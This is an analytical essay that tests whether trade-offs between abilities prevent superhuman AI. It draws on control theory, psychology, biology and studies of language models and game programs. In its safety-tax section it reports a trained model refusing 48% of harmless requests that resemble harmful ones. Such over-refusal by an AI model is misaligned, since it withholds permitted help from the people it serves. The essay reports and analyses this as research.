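Unstable systems are harder to control because the integral is positive for them, so the controller must amplify more than it suppresses. Stein's example is a broomstick balanced on the hand. The stick topples at a rate *p* = √(*g*/*L*), where *g* is the acceleration of gravity and *L* is the stick's length, so a short stick falls faster. The integral equals π*p*. If the person spreads the amplification evenly over an available bandwidth Ω, the sensitivity is e^(π*p*/Ω) throughout that band. Stein estimates that people can control such movements up to about 2 cycles per second, or 12.6 radians per second. The formula then gives a sensitivity of 2.2 for a one-metre stick and 12 for a ten-centimetre stick. At a sensitivity of 12, even small mistakes topple the stick, which is why nobody can balance a pencil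 on a fingertip for long.

A machine with ten times the bandwidth would have a sensitivity of 1.1 for the long stick and 1.3 for the short one, so it would balance the short stick more securely than the person balances the long one. The machine obeys the same law and must absorb the same total as the person for each stick, but it can spread that total over its wider bandwidth. So even a strict conservation law allows one controller to beat another at every version of a task.

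The law's total is zero only if the loop's response fades fast enough at high frequencies. Emami-Naeini and de Roover give an example of a stable loop whose response fades more slowly, where the total is −π/2, so the improvement exceeds the deterioration. Such a loop is an idealisation, since Stein's point about bandwidth implies that the response of real hardware eventually fades faster. Changing the system itself is more practical. *Frequency Domain Properties and Fundamental Limits of Buffer-Feedback Regulation in Biochemical Systems* (2018) proves that buffering, in which a cell's reserve of a substance absorbs surpluses and makes up shortages, lowers the total in proportion to the rate of buffering.

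Bode's law supports the middle claim for a single task, suppressing disturbances at different frequencies. It doesn't link skill at chess to skill at medicine. Apart from the no-free-lunch theorems, neither Kelly nor Hoel identifies a conserved quantity that would link them.

### The Pareto frontier

Whether a trade-off affects a particular design depends on how good the design already is. Suppose a company can build four delivery vans, with these scores out of 100:

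| Van | Speed | Load |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 |
| B | 60 | 60 |
| C | 20 | 80 |
| D | 50 | 40 |

Vans A, B and C form the *Pareto frontier*, the set of designs that cannot improve in one ability without getting worse in another. A customer who owns van B and wants more speed must accept a smaller load. Van D lies inside the frontier, so the trade-off does not bind its owner, who can replace it with van B and get both more speed and a larger load.

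The frontier also depends on what the designers have to work with. With a better engine, the company might build a van that scores 90 on speed and 85 on load, and the old vans would no longer be on the frontier.

This gives a sharper version of premise 3, that humans are at or near their limit. Suppose a person's scores on all the abilities that matter lie on the frontier of everything that anyone could ever build. Then no possible system beats the person at one of these abilities without being worse at another. But this supposition restates the strong claim, so a defender needs direct evidence that people are on the frontier, and examples of trade-offs in squirrels and calculators don't provide it. Being *near* the frontier would not be enough, because a machine could still beat people at everything by a small margin.

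### Speed and accuracy

The trade-off between speed and accuracy is a good test case because a simple formula shows when it binds and how to escape it. Psychologists use the *drift-diffusion model* to describe quick decisions, such as whether a cloud of dots on a screen is drifting left or right. In the model, a person starts at zero, adds up noisy evidence as it arrives, and answers "right" when the total reaches *a* or "left" when it reaches −*a*.

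Suppose the dots are really moving right. The total then moves towards the correct answer at an average rate *v*, called the drift, while random noise of size *s* pushes it back and forth. The threshold *a* is the amount of evidence that the person waits for. The model gives

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2*va*/*s*²))

mean time = (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*va*/*s*²),

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. The table shows the results for five settings.

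| Drift *v* | Noise *s* | Threshold *a* | Error rate | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 11.9% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.8% | 1.93 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.8% | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.03% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.8% | 0.48 |

From the first row to the second, the person doubles the threshold, makes far fewer errors and takes two and a half times as long. With drift and noise fixed, the person can become more accurate only by raising the threshold, so every threshold gives a point on the frontier between speed and accuracy.

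In the third row, the drift has doubled instead, perhaps because the dots are clearer or the person has better eyesight. The person is now both faster and more accurate than in the first row. There is still a trade-off, since raising the threshold would slow decisions down, but the person can now be more accurate at any given speed.

The last two rows show that a better component may need a new setting before both speed and accuracy improve. Halving the noise makes errors very rare but lengthens the decision time from 0.76 to 1.00, because random pushes no longer carry the total to a threshold early. If the person also halves the threshold, the result matches the row with doubled drift.

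People can also change the threshold from one question to the next, so being fast but careless on one question does not make them permanently careless. They can answer easy questions quickly and take care over hard ones, much as some AI systems spend longer on harder problems.

### Combining fast parts with precise ones

Nerves also trade speed against accuracy, because both depend on the same limited space and energy. A nerve of a given thickness has room for a few wide fibres, which carry signals quickly, or many thin ones, which carry more information but more slowly. *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control* (Nakahira, Liu et al., 2019) expresses this as *R* = λ*T*, where *R* is the information rate, *T* is the delay and λ represents the available space and energy. If λ is fixed, doubling the information rate doubles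 the delay, but a nerve with twice the λ can carry information at the same rate with half the delay.

The human eye relies on one nerve with fewer, thicker fibres and another with more, thinner ones. The vestibular nerve, which carries signals about head movements from the inner ear, has about 20,000 fibres with an average diameter of 3 micrometres. The reflex that depends on it corrects the eyes' position in about 10 milliseconds. The optic nerve has about a million fibres with an average diameter of 0.6 micrometres, and visual corrections take about 100 milliseconds.

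Nakahira and colleagues suggest a way to notice the difference. If you wave a hand from side to side while holding your head still, the hand starts to blur at one or two cycles per second, but if you shake your head and keep the hand still, it stays sharp up to about 20 cycles per second.

Neither loop is both fast and precise, but together they keep the eye on its target. The reflex can work with coarse information because it needs only the speed of the head in three dimensions. Vision can be slow because people usually see a moving object in advance and can predict its path. Nakahira and colleagues call such a combination a *diversity-enabled sweet spot*.

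Nakahira and colleagues also tested the idea with a driving game based on mountain biking. Players steered along a winding trail while a motor jolted the wheel to imitate bumps. Some runs had only bumps, some only bends and some both. Errors in the runs with both correlated with the sum of the errors from the bumps-only and bends-only runs (0.57), and did not differ significantly from that sum. The researchers conclude that they can analyse the reflex that handles bumps separately from the planning that handles bends. This evidence is only suggestive, since a test can miss a real difference. In a second experiment, with four players, they added delay and made the steering coarser, and the errors from the two changes again roughly added up.

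Their model makes it possible to calculate what specialisation gains. If the bumps and the bends are equally large, the worst-case error is at least

*T*₁ + *T*₀ + 1/(2^*R*₁ − 1) + 1/(2^*R*₂ − 1),

where *T*₁ and *R*₁ describe the reflex nerve, *R*₂ describes the planning nerve, and *T*₀ is a fixed delay elsewhere in the reflex loop. The delay of the planning nerve does not appear, because the rider sees the trail early enough to make up for it. Let λ be 0.1 for each nerve, let *T*₀ be 10 and let the rider see 20 steps ahead. The best reflex nerve then has a delay of about 4, and the best planning nerve has a delay of 20, for a total error of 17.5. If both nerves must have the same delay, the best compromise is about 5, and the error rises to 19.8. Since 10 of this is the fixed delay, specialisation removes about a quarter of the error that a designer can do anything about.

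*Internal Feedback in Biological Control* (2021) explains that mixing different parts is not enough without an architecture that makes good use of each one. One of its examples is virtual memory, which lets a computer combine a small, fast memory with a large, slow one.

Hoel's objection to superintelligence concerns a single integrated system. A pair of eyes that moves smoothly as its owner walks is surely integrated in any ordinary sense, yet it is built out of specialists. The example extends only so far, because the errors add up this simply only when bumps and bends are independent and small enough for each layer to handle its own. Dividing the work between layers does not help if two tasks need the same part at the same moment.

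### When trade-offs are hard to see

Biologists have found that abilities can rise and fall together even when there is a trade-off between them, so critics can't refute the no-free-lunch argument just by showing that abilities are correlated in this way.

Macmillan's *Life history traits are shaped by trade-offs*, part of an ecology textbook, describes a clear trade-off between two traits that draw on the same resources. Across 14 populations and species of goldenrod, plants that make more seeds make smaller ones. Biologists expected the same trade-off in many other species, but found that the number of offspring varies a great deal while their size hardly changes. According to the textbook, this is because selection often favours one best size, so an individual with extra energy can only use it to have more offspring.

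Another explanation applies even when two traits compete directly. A rich family may have both a bigger house and a better car than a poor one, although neither family can spend the same money twice. Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong modeled this idea in 1986. In their model, each animal acquires an amount *A* of some resource and allocates a fraction *p* to one trait and the rest to another, so the traits are *Ap* and *A*(1 − *p*). For any one animal, each additional unit of the first trait means one unit less of the second.

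Across a population, the result depends on how much animals differ in *A* and in *p*. Let *A* have mean μ and spread σ (its standard deviation), let *p* have mean 1/2 and spread τ, and suppose that *A* and *p* are independent. The *covariance* of the two traits is positive if animals with more of one tend to have more of the other. It equals a quarter of the variance of the traits' sum, minus a quarter of the variance of their difference. The sum is just *A*, with variance σ². The difference is *A*(2*p* − 1), with variance 4τ²(μ² + σ²). So

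covariance = σ²/4 − τ²(μ² + σ²).

With μ = 10 and τ = 0.1, the covariance is 6.25 − 1.25 = +5.0 if animals differ widely in how much they acquire (σ = 5), and 0.25 − 1.01 = −0.76 if they all acquire nearly the same amount (σ = 1). The sign changes at σ ≈ 2. Every animal in both populations faces the same one-for-one trade-off, but an observer who measured only the two traits would miss it in the first population.

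Under this model, Kelly and Hoel could be right about trade-offs even if people who are good at one thing are usually good at others, and even if the same is true of language models. But the model also supports the earlier calculation with budgets of 100 and 300, where a trade-off did not lead to a weakness. In the population with σ = 5, an animal that does very well on one trait probably does well on the other too, because it has more resources to divide between them.

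### Are humans near the limit?

Kelly offers little direct evidence that they are, beyond asking why they couldn't be. A defender could add that brains use a lot of energy, and that natural selection has had a very long time to produce improvements that need little extra energy, so we would expect none to be left.

Kelly's own account of evolution weakens this defence. In his essay on The Technium, he says bacteria and cockroaches are "as highly evolved as humans", because every living species comes from three billion years of unbroken reproduction. If so, a long evolutionary history may only make a species good at reproducing in its own surroundings, and doesn't bring it close to the limit of intelligence.

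A blogger develops this reply at length in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, which answers both Kelly and Hoel. The post accepts that nothing can be optimal in every dimension. It denies that the limits on human brains apply to minds in general, and it gives several reasons why evolution may have stopped where it did:

- Brains use a lot of energy, which an animal has to find as food, and they must get rid of heat.
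- A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and a much wider canal would make it harder to walk on two legs.
- Smaller and more densely packed neurons seem to process complex information better, but neurons in the human cortex are already close to the size at which random openings in their membranes make them fire by mistake.
- Connections between distant regions of the brain are costly, and signals along them would eventually be too slow for an animal in the wild.

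The blogger presents much of this as possible explanation and does not estimate how much any of these factors has limited intelligence. Most of them trade intelligence against something else, such as food, heat or walking, rather than against another kind of intelligence. The birth canal is a case of conflicting requirements, and the brain's energy supply is a shared budget, but a machine doesn't have to be born and can draw on a power station. People might therefore be on the frontier for a walking, foraging mammal and still be far inside the frontier for a machine.

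Of these examples, neuron size best supports premise 3, because the limit comes from the physics of the components, but it applies to only one kind of component. The blogger accepts that silicon chips have limits too, and that brains had strong advantages over supercomputers even at many fairly simple tasks, mostly because so many neurons work at once. The blogger thinks we can use such comparisons to judge how long machines might take to catch up, but not whether they can.

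The blogger also questions what evolution was selecting for. Early humans' survival and reproduction depended largely on their standing within a group, and being well liked could help them more than being right. Some of the resulting habits of thought may even hinder predicting and controlling the wider world. Human groups also think inefficiently, because their members communicate in slow, vague language and each has to learn much of what the others already know. The blogger takes Kelly and Hoel to hold that integrating different skills requires more resources than any other part of general intelligence. If so, a system that could do it with fewer resources would have an advantage where they expect generalists to struggle.

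As with chess, however, low scores in one area do not prove that people are inside the frontier. Many organisms can grow much faster than they normally do in nature, which suggests that rapid growth would harm them in some other way. Likewise, weak human memory for digits might be a trade-off for some other ability. To show that a person is inside the frontier, one has to show that the ability could improve without such a trade-off.

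Kelly's limit might also come from the environment rather than the brain. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, considers the argument that extra intelligence brings little benefit beyond a certain point because the environment is too unpredictable. Weather, for example, is harder to forecast further ahead because small measurement errors grow over time. Many kinds of prediction need exponentially more measurements as they reach further into the future. Sotala accepts that these limits are real but, like the commenter who brought up the speed of light, denies that they put humans close to the maximum.

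People in some professions seem to perform worse than humans could. Sotala cites a comparison by James Shanteau (1992), in which weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters perform well, while stockbrokers, court judges and parole officers perform badly. Sotala attributes the difference mainly to feedback. Forecasters soon find out whether they were right, but in some fields experienced practitioners are little better than novices because they rarely learn from their mistakes. Better feedback would improve their judgement without making them worse at anything else, so they are inside even the human frontier. A machine might gain less than this suggests, though, because it would also have trouble learning where feedback is scarce.

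People and machines can face the same limit and still perform at different levels. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on the limits that complexity theory sets on computation, uses the example of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. Neither people nor computers have a known method that solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time. But by accepting an approximate answer, a program has found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible, far closer than any person could get by hand.

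### What savants show

Hoel's evidence from human psychology is *savants*, people with an extraordinary skill in something like calculation, music or memory who have serious difficulties in other areas. He pictures the aspects of thought as sliders, most of them connected so that pushing one up pulls others down. On this view, savants have these difficulties because one of their sliders is unusually high.

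Part of this pattern comes from how savants are defined. People who calculate brilliantly and have no disability are usually called gifted, not savants. If we look only at people who combine a great talent with a great difficulty, we will find the two together whether or not one causes the other. A fair test would include everyone who has the talent and measure whether they have more difficulties than other people.

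The blogger replies that some savants function well in general and seem to have lost nothing notable in exchange for their skill. Such people would be hard to explain if the trade-offs were a necessary feature of thinking. They are easier to explain if evolution has settled on a design that is better only than similar designs, because unusual development or an injury might then occasionally produce a better one, although it does harm far more often. A single well-documented case of a large gain without a loss would show that ordinary brains could be better at that skill without being worse at anything else. However, the post does not describe one in detail, and a person who functions well may still have lost something that nobody measured.

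Its other reply is that different mental abilities correlate positively in most people, while trade-offs between them should produce negative correlations. But they need not. In the acquisition–allocation model, if people differ enough in their total resources, their abilities will correlate positively even though every ability competes with every other for those resources.

But a defender of the strong claim who uses the model in this way must also accept that most people have far fewer resources than the people with the most, because the correlations come out positive only when resources differ greatly between people. The defender can still say that the most able people have reached the maximum. Savants are not evidence for this, and even if every savant's talent came with an equal loss elsewhere, that would show only that human brains face strict trade-offs, not that machines have the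 same total resources.

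## What is limited in an AI system

A language model can draw on far more energy than a brain, but its abilities could also compete for other resources:

- *Parameters* are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Everything it learns has to fit into them.
- *Training compute and data* are the calculations and the text that go into setting those numbers. Researchers count text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.
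- *Post-training* is a shorter round of training for a model that has already learned from a huge amount of text. It teaches the model to follow instructions, for example, or to refuse dangerous requests.
- *Time per answer* depends mainly on how many tokens the model generates before it finishes answering.

Experiments have found losses connected with each of these. But most of these experiments compare a model with other versions of itself, so they test premise 2, that a gain in one ability is a loss in another. They don't show that the loss takes the model below human level.

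### Parameters and training data

The best-known competition for parameters is between languages. In 2020, Conneau and colleagues studied models that learn many languages at once. According to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), languages with little text benefited from text in related languages, but adding more languages to a model of fixed size eventually lowered performance in the languages with plenty of text. This became known as the *curse of multilinguality*.

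Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured how far a larger model removes the curse. They ran 774 training experiments on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They scored each model by its *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. Their formula for the loss in one language is

loss = *L* + *A* × *K*^0.11 / *N*^α + *B* × *K*^−0.04 / *D*^β,

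where *K* is the number of languages, *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens per language, and the other letters are constants fitted to the experiments. The first fraction grows with *K* because the languages share the parameters. The second shrinks with *K* because text in one language partly makes up for missing text in another. Going from one language to four raises the first fraction by 16% and lowers the second by 5%.

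According to Longpre and colleagues, a model can cover four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them if it has 1.4 times as many parameters and trains on 2.74 times as much text, which is 32% less text per language. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so it rises by a factor of 3.8.

The alternative would be four separate models of the original size, each covering a quarter of the languages. Together they would need four times the original compute and parameters. The shared model saves very little training compute, but it fits the same skills into about a third of the parameters. It is slower to run than any one of the four because every answer uses a model 1.4 times as large.

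More money can buy more parameters but not always more text. The formula assumes an equal supply of fresh text in every language. The experiments on Hindi and Swahili had to repeat the same text many times in training, and each repetition improved the models less than the one before.

The competition also depends on which languages share the model. Longpre and colleagues used models with 2 billion parameters to estimate how each of 38 languages affects each of the others. A score of 0 means that adding a second language neither helps nor hurts the first, so a model trained on equal amounts of both needs twice as many tokens as a single-language model to reach the same loss. The average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. At this size, languages usually interfered with each other, although close relatives such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped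 one another.

Specialists had a clearer advantage in another of their experiments. They trained 2-billion-parameter models from scratch on a single language, and compared them with multilingual models of the same size that received further training in that language alone. The multilingual models did better at first, but the models trained from scratch overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Longpre and colleagues don't explain why. Starting with a multilingual model seems to save time when training is short, but a model trained on only one language can end up ahead with enough training.

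For a model of fixed size, these results often support the middle claim, at least for languages. They provide little support for the strong claim, because no law requires a model to be so small that its second language falls below human level.

### Forgetting and the safety tax

*Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on a narrower set of examples. It often damages abilities that those examples don't exercise, which researchers call *forgetting*. The old and new abilities depend on the same parameters, and the new examples don't correct changes that harm the old abilities. Forgetting can happen even when a model has room for both sets of abilities, because it results from training them one after the other.

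The best-studied case is the loss of reasoning ability after safety training. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before it answers. They compared two training sets, each with 1,000 examples of harmful questions and safe replies, and went through each set five times. The replies in DirectRefusal are a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal, while those in SafeChain contain longer reasoning written by another model. The table shows the model's average score on three math and science tests and the share of harmful questions it answered harmfully.

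| Version of the model | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After further training on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After further training on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training made the model more capable and less safe, and safety training reversed both changes. Huang and colleagues concluded that this trade-off seemed unavoidable when one kind of training follows the other. But they noticed that SafeChain lowered a different model's score on the science test by only about 1 point. That model was made by DeepSeek, and another DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain replies, so they suspected that training on examples in a familiar style reduces capability less.

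Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this idea on s1.1-7B, a smaller model of the same kind. Ordinary fine-tuning on DirectRefusal cut its reasoning score from 57.8% to 18.5%. They then had the model put the same examples into its own words and fine-tuned a fresh copy on the result. This copy scored 48.7%. It gave safe answers to 96.3% of harmful requests, compared with 99.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 38.3% before any safety training.

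Rewording the examples let one copy keep 30 points more of its reasoning score than the other, although both had the same number of parameters and learned to refuse nearly the same requests. If safety and reasoning were competing for a fixed number of parameters, the rewording should have made little difference. Most of the loss therefore came from the way the model learned to refuse. Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals, which suggests that the model could already recognise harmful requests and had little new to store.

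Some of the scores are too low for lost knowledge to explain. One of the four reasoning tests, MMLU-Pro, offers up to ten choices per question, so random guessing would score about 10%. After fine-tuning on a third set of safety examples, the model scored 4.3%. It probably failed to give a usable answer to many questions, perhaps because the test allowed only 5,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together.

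Reasoning training can raise a model's mathematics score while lowering its knowledge score, but the drop may not be entirely due to lost knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model, scored 19.2% on a mathematics test and 57.4% on MMLU-Pro. s1.1-7B, the reasoning model made from it, scored 81.4% and 28.7%. These scores don't show how much of the drop on MMLU-Pro came from forgetting and how much came from failing to finish in time.

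Other methods reduce the safety tax further. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) let the model write its own answers during training, while a frozen copy given extra safety instructions supplied a correction at each token. The corrections were largest in roughly the first ten tokens of a reply, where the model starts to comply or refuse. In five models, the method gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than fine-tuning on fixed examples.

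Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train on safety and reasoning at the same time, and their method shows how abilities can share parameters without conflict. Training changes all the parameters a little at each step, so a step is a direction in a space with one dimension per parameter. Let **s** be the direction that improves safety fastest and **r** the direction that improves reasoning fastest. A small step along **s** harms reasoning only if the product **s**·**r** is negative. When it is, the method replaces **s** with

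**s**′ = **s** − (**s**·**r** / |**r**|²) **r**,

which removes the part of the step that points against **r**.

For example, take a model with only two parameters, with **r** = (1, 0) and **s** = (−1, 2). Then **s**·**r** = −1, so a step along **s** makes reasoning worse. The corrected step is **s**′ = (0, 2), which still improves safety and, for a small step, leaves reasoning unchanged. The corrected step is zero only if **s** and **r** point in exactly opposite directions. A model in that position is on the Pareto frontier for small steps. Long training on both goals may bring a model there, but a model elsewhere can improve at one goal without getting worse at the other.

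Sun and colleagues applied the method to a model with 7 billion parameters. Its average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while its average on mathematics, coding and knowledge tests fell from 65.5 to 64.8. The drop was larger on one of the two coding tests, from 39.8 to 33.7. The model also refused 48% of harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones, up from 5% before safety training. When the researchers added training on harmless requests, the rate of false refusals fell to 22%, but the average score on two safety tests fell from 99 to 96.

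There is no agreement on whether making a model safer must always cause some loss of ability. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that earlier methods had reduced the loss but still left a slight one. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must reduce the other. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that, in models that carry out tasks with tools, safety gains survived further training in helpfulness, contrary to most earlier results.

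The size of the tax varies so much with the method that a single measurement is weak evidence about any underlying limit. The first model must have been well inside the frontier, since rewording cut the loss from 39 points to 9. Nobody has shown where the frontier is, so a small trade-off between safety and reasoning could still exist.

### Reasoning and following instructions

Reasoning training can also make models worse at following instructions. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 reasoning models on 420 mathematics problems with added instructions, such as to answer in Chinese or to avoid commas. The best model followed all the instructions in only 51% of the problems.

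To find out whether reasoning training was responsible, they trained several models themselves. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. *Reinforcement learning* here means rewarding the model for correct answers to mathematics problems. In the last row, the model also got a small reward for putting special markers around its reasoning.

| Training | Followed all instructions | Mathematics score |
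|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Worked examples, then reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 32.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with the bonus | 14.5% | 24.8% |

Among the three trained versions, the better a version was at mathematics, the worse it was at following instructions. But the version with the bonus followed instructions almost as well as the untrained model and got nearly twice its mathematics score. For a smaller model, the bonus version beat the untrained one on both measures, although its lead in following instructions was only four problems out of 420. The bonus made little difference to models that already specialised in mathematics.

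Like the safety tax, this loss seems to depend heavily on what the training rewards. When training rewards only correct answers, a model gets no reward for following an instruction about commas. In *Beyond the Trade-off*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to reward instruction-following as well. They report that instruction-following improved greatly while reasoning performance held steady.

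### Time per answer

Reasoning models usually do better when they generate more tokens before answering. On a given set of chips, time spent on one question is not available for another, but a company can add chips to answer more questions at once. Competition between demands within a single answer is harder to avoid. When Fu and colleagues repeated the instructions at the end of the reasoning in their mathematics test, Qwen3-32B followed all of them in 59% of the problems, up from 44%, but its share of correct solutions fell from 70% to 64%.

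On some tasks, extra reasoning lowers accuracy, an effect called *inverse scaling*. Gema, Hägele and colleagues designed tasks to produce it for *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025). In one, they told the model that it had, say, an apple and an orange, added up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits it had. The answer was always two. They compared different amounts of reasoning either by asking for more or less of it (the *controlled* version) or by collecting five answers to each question and ranking them by length (the *natural* version).

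In both versions of the experiment, Claude Opus 4 got almost every question right with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% with long reasoning. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell further in the natural version, from 70% among its shortest answers to 30% among its longest when there were five distractions. That comparison doesn't show that length caused the mistakes, because a confused model may write more. When the researchers controlled the amount of reasoning, R1's accuracy stayed roughly flat.

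In another task, the models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. With longer reasoning, Claude Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted grades less well. A few examples of students with their real grades largely corrected this. Inverse scaling was not universal, though. OpenAI's o3 did better with more reasoning when the distractions were computer code, and none of the models lost accuracy on standard arithmetic tests.

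These results are poor evidence of a shortage of time, because the models did worse with more of it. A system that uses time well can stop early, so extra time should never hurt it. These models did worse because they didn't stop when they should have, or went back to the distractions after considering the simple answer.

Better training can make longer reasoning more useful. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), an untrained audio model's performance collapsed when it reasoned for longer, and after standard reinforcement learning, longer reasoning brought no clear benefit. When training rewarded the quality of the reasoning, longer reasoning improved performance. With an added penalty for unnecessary reasoning, accuracy peaked at 77.1% after only 35 to 40 tokens.

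A system can also set how much to reason before it starts, as people can change their threshold in the speed–accuracy model. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested 15 models and found that explicit reasoning can make them worse at following instructions. One of its remedies is a separate classifier that determines whether a question needs reasoning, so the model keeps both a fast method and a slow one.

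### The case for specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues make several arguments besides the one from finite energy. The first is about competition. Natural selection tends to favour organisms that suit their niche, and firms that perform below some threshold disappear from markets. Goldfeder and colleagues expect the same to happen to AI models that are too expensive, unreliable or inaccurate for the jobs that matter.

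They next argue that finding a good plan in an arbitrary environment can take an impossible amount of computation, but that a specialist can use regularities in the environments it deals with. Their main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which was far more accurate than earlier methods.

Goldfeder and colleagues also answer an objection based on the *bitter lesson*, Richard Sutton's observation that methods which make good use of growing computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. They accept the lesson but distinguish building in knowledge of a subject from focusing on that subject. As computing power grows, engineers may need to know less about proteins to build a good protein model, but the model will still do better if it specializes in proteins.

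The argument from finite energy fits the language experiments fairly well. If ten times as many languages require about nine times as much training compute, each added language needs nearly as much compute as each of the original ones, and an unlimited number of languages would need unlimited compute. But people speak a finite number of languages and do a finite number of jobs, so training one system on all of them would take a finite, though possibly enormous, amount of compute. A company that can afford a specialist for each job may be able to afford one system that does them all. The compute needed could also grow more slowly for tasks that share more structure than languages do.

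The argument from competition is about which systems people will choose, and competition doesn't always favour specialists. If customers only need performance above a threshold, a generalist that passes it can survive even if a specialist scores higher. A customer with ten tasks may also prefer one system that does all of them well to ten systems that are each slightly better at one.

General models can also beat specialised models in the specialists' own field. On the mathematics problems that Fu and colleagues used, without the added instructions, the general model Qwen3-8B solved 70%, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a mathematics specialist of similar size from the same developer, solved 47%. With the instructions added, Qwen3-8B followed all of them four times as often as the specialist. The comparison is uneven because Qwen3-8B belongs to a later generation and the older model doesn't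 separate its reasoning from its answer. A mathematics specialist built with the newer methods might well be ahead again. A generalist can therefore beat an older specialist and still lose to a newer one, as we would expect from the weak claim.

Goldfeder and colleagues don't conclude that generality is bad. Where a job needs several abilities, they recommend combining specialists into a larger system.

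### Systems that contain specialists

Some language models already divide their work internally. In a *mixture of experts*, parts of the model contain many smaller networks, called experts, and a *router* sends each token to one or a few of them. Adding experts takes more memory but hardly slows the model, because each token still uses only a few. The experts need not match human subjects such as law or medicine, since the division of labour develops during training. Goldfeder and colleagues see the use of these models as an admission that sharing every parameter between all tasks has limits.

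A model can also pass work to a separate program. A language model that is bad at arithmetic can send a multiplication to a calculator. The whole system then multiplies as well as the calculator, provided that the model uses it when needed and enters the right numbers.

Suppose there are ten domains with one specialist for each, and that every specialist answers 95% of questions correctly in its own domain and 40% elsewhere. A router sends each question to the right specialist 97% of the time. In every domain, the combined system is correct on

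0.97 × 95% + 0.03 × 40% = 93.35%

of questions. It loses to each specialist by 1.65 percentage points in that specialist's own domain, so it isn't the best system at anything, as the weak claim allows. But a single specialist that had to answer questions from all ten domains equally would average only 45.5%.

If the best people score 90% in each domain, the combined system beats them in all ten. Each specialist fits the strong claim, since it is superhuman in one domain and far below human level in the other nine, but the combined system is a counterexample. The router doesn't have to be perfect. If it picks the right specialist a fraction *q* of the time, the system scores 40% + *q* × 55%, which is above 90% when *q* is greater than about 0.91.

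The example leaves out the resources needed to train and store ten specialists and the time the router takes to run. The router may also make most of its mistakes on difficult or ambiguous questions, where the choice of specialist matters most. Some questions belong to more than one domain, so one specialist may not be enough. Whether a clinical trial broke the law, for instance, depends on both medicine and law.

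Small losses in accuracy also add up over a long job. Suppose a job has ten steps, the steps succeed or fail independently, and one failure ruins the job. A specialist that is right 95% of the time would finish 60% of such jobs if every step lay in its domain, while the combined system would finish 50%.

The most serious omission is a task outside all ten domains. On such a task, even a perfect router could choose only among specialists that score 40%, and a person who learns quickly might do better. The system would then have a real weakness, but its engineers could remove it by training an eleventh specialist if they had the data.

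## Superhuman game programs and their failures

Programs that play board games are the clearest examples of superhuman ability. The developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, say it is stronger than any human even on old or cheap hardware. They never tried to teach it conversation, so it didn't lose that ability by becoming good at chess, although its inability to converse looks like the kind of weakness that Kelly and Hoel predict.

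### Absent abilities and traded ones

An ability is *absent* when a system never had the training or the parts for it, and *traded* when getting better at something else made it worse. A low score doesn't show which happened. Engineers can find out by adding the missing ability without giving the system more resources, and checking whether its other abilities get worse.

DeepMind's program AlphaZero is given only the rules of a game, starts with random moves and learns by playing against itself. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it reached a superhuman level at chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go within 24 hours, and beat a world-champion program at each. The method was the same for all three, but *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that training produced a different network for each game, and that the chess network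 cannot play Go well. The chess network is weak at Go because it was never trained on Go, not because it is strong at chess.

A computer that stores all three networks and picks the right one for each game is superhuman at all three games. This doesn't show that a single network could learn them just as well. The language experiments suggest that a network of fixed size might lose some ability.

A volunteer filled a gap of this kind in KataGo, David Wu's open-source Go program. The standard Go board has 19 lines a side. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, the official networks "start to behave nonsensically" on boards with 30 or more. After months of extra training, the volunteer's version almost always beats the official ones on those boards. A test for a trade-off would also have to compare the two versions on the standard board.

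### Weak programs that beat KataGo

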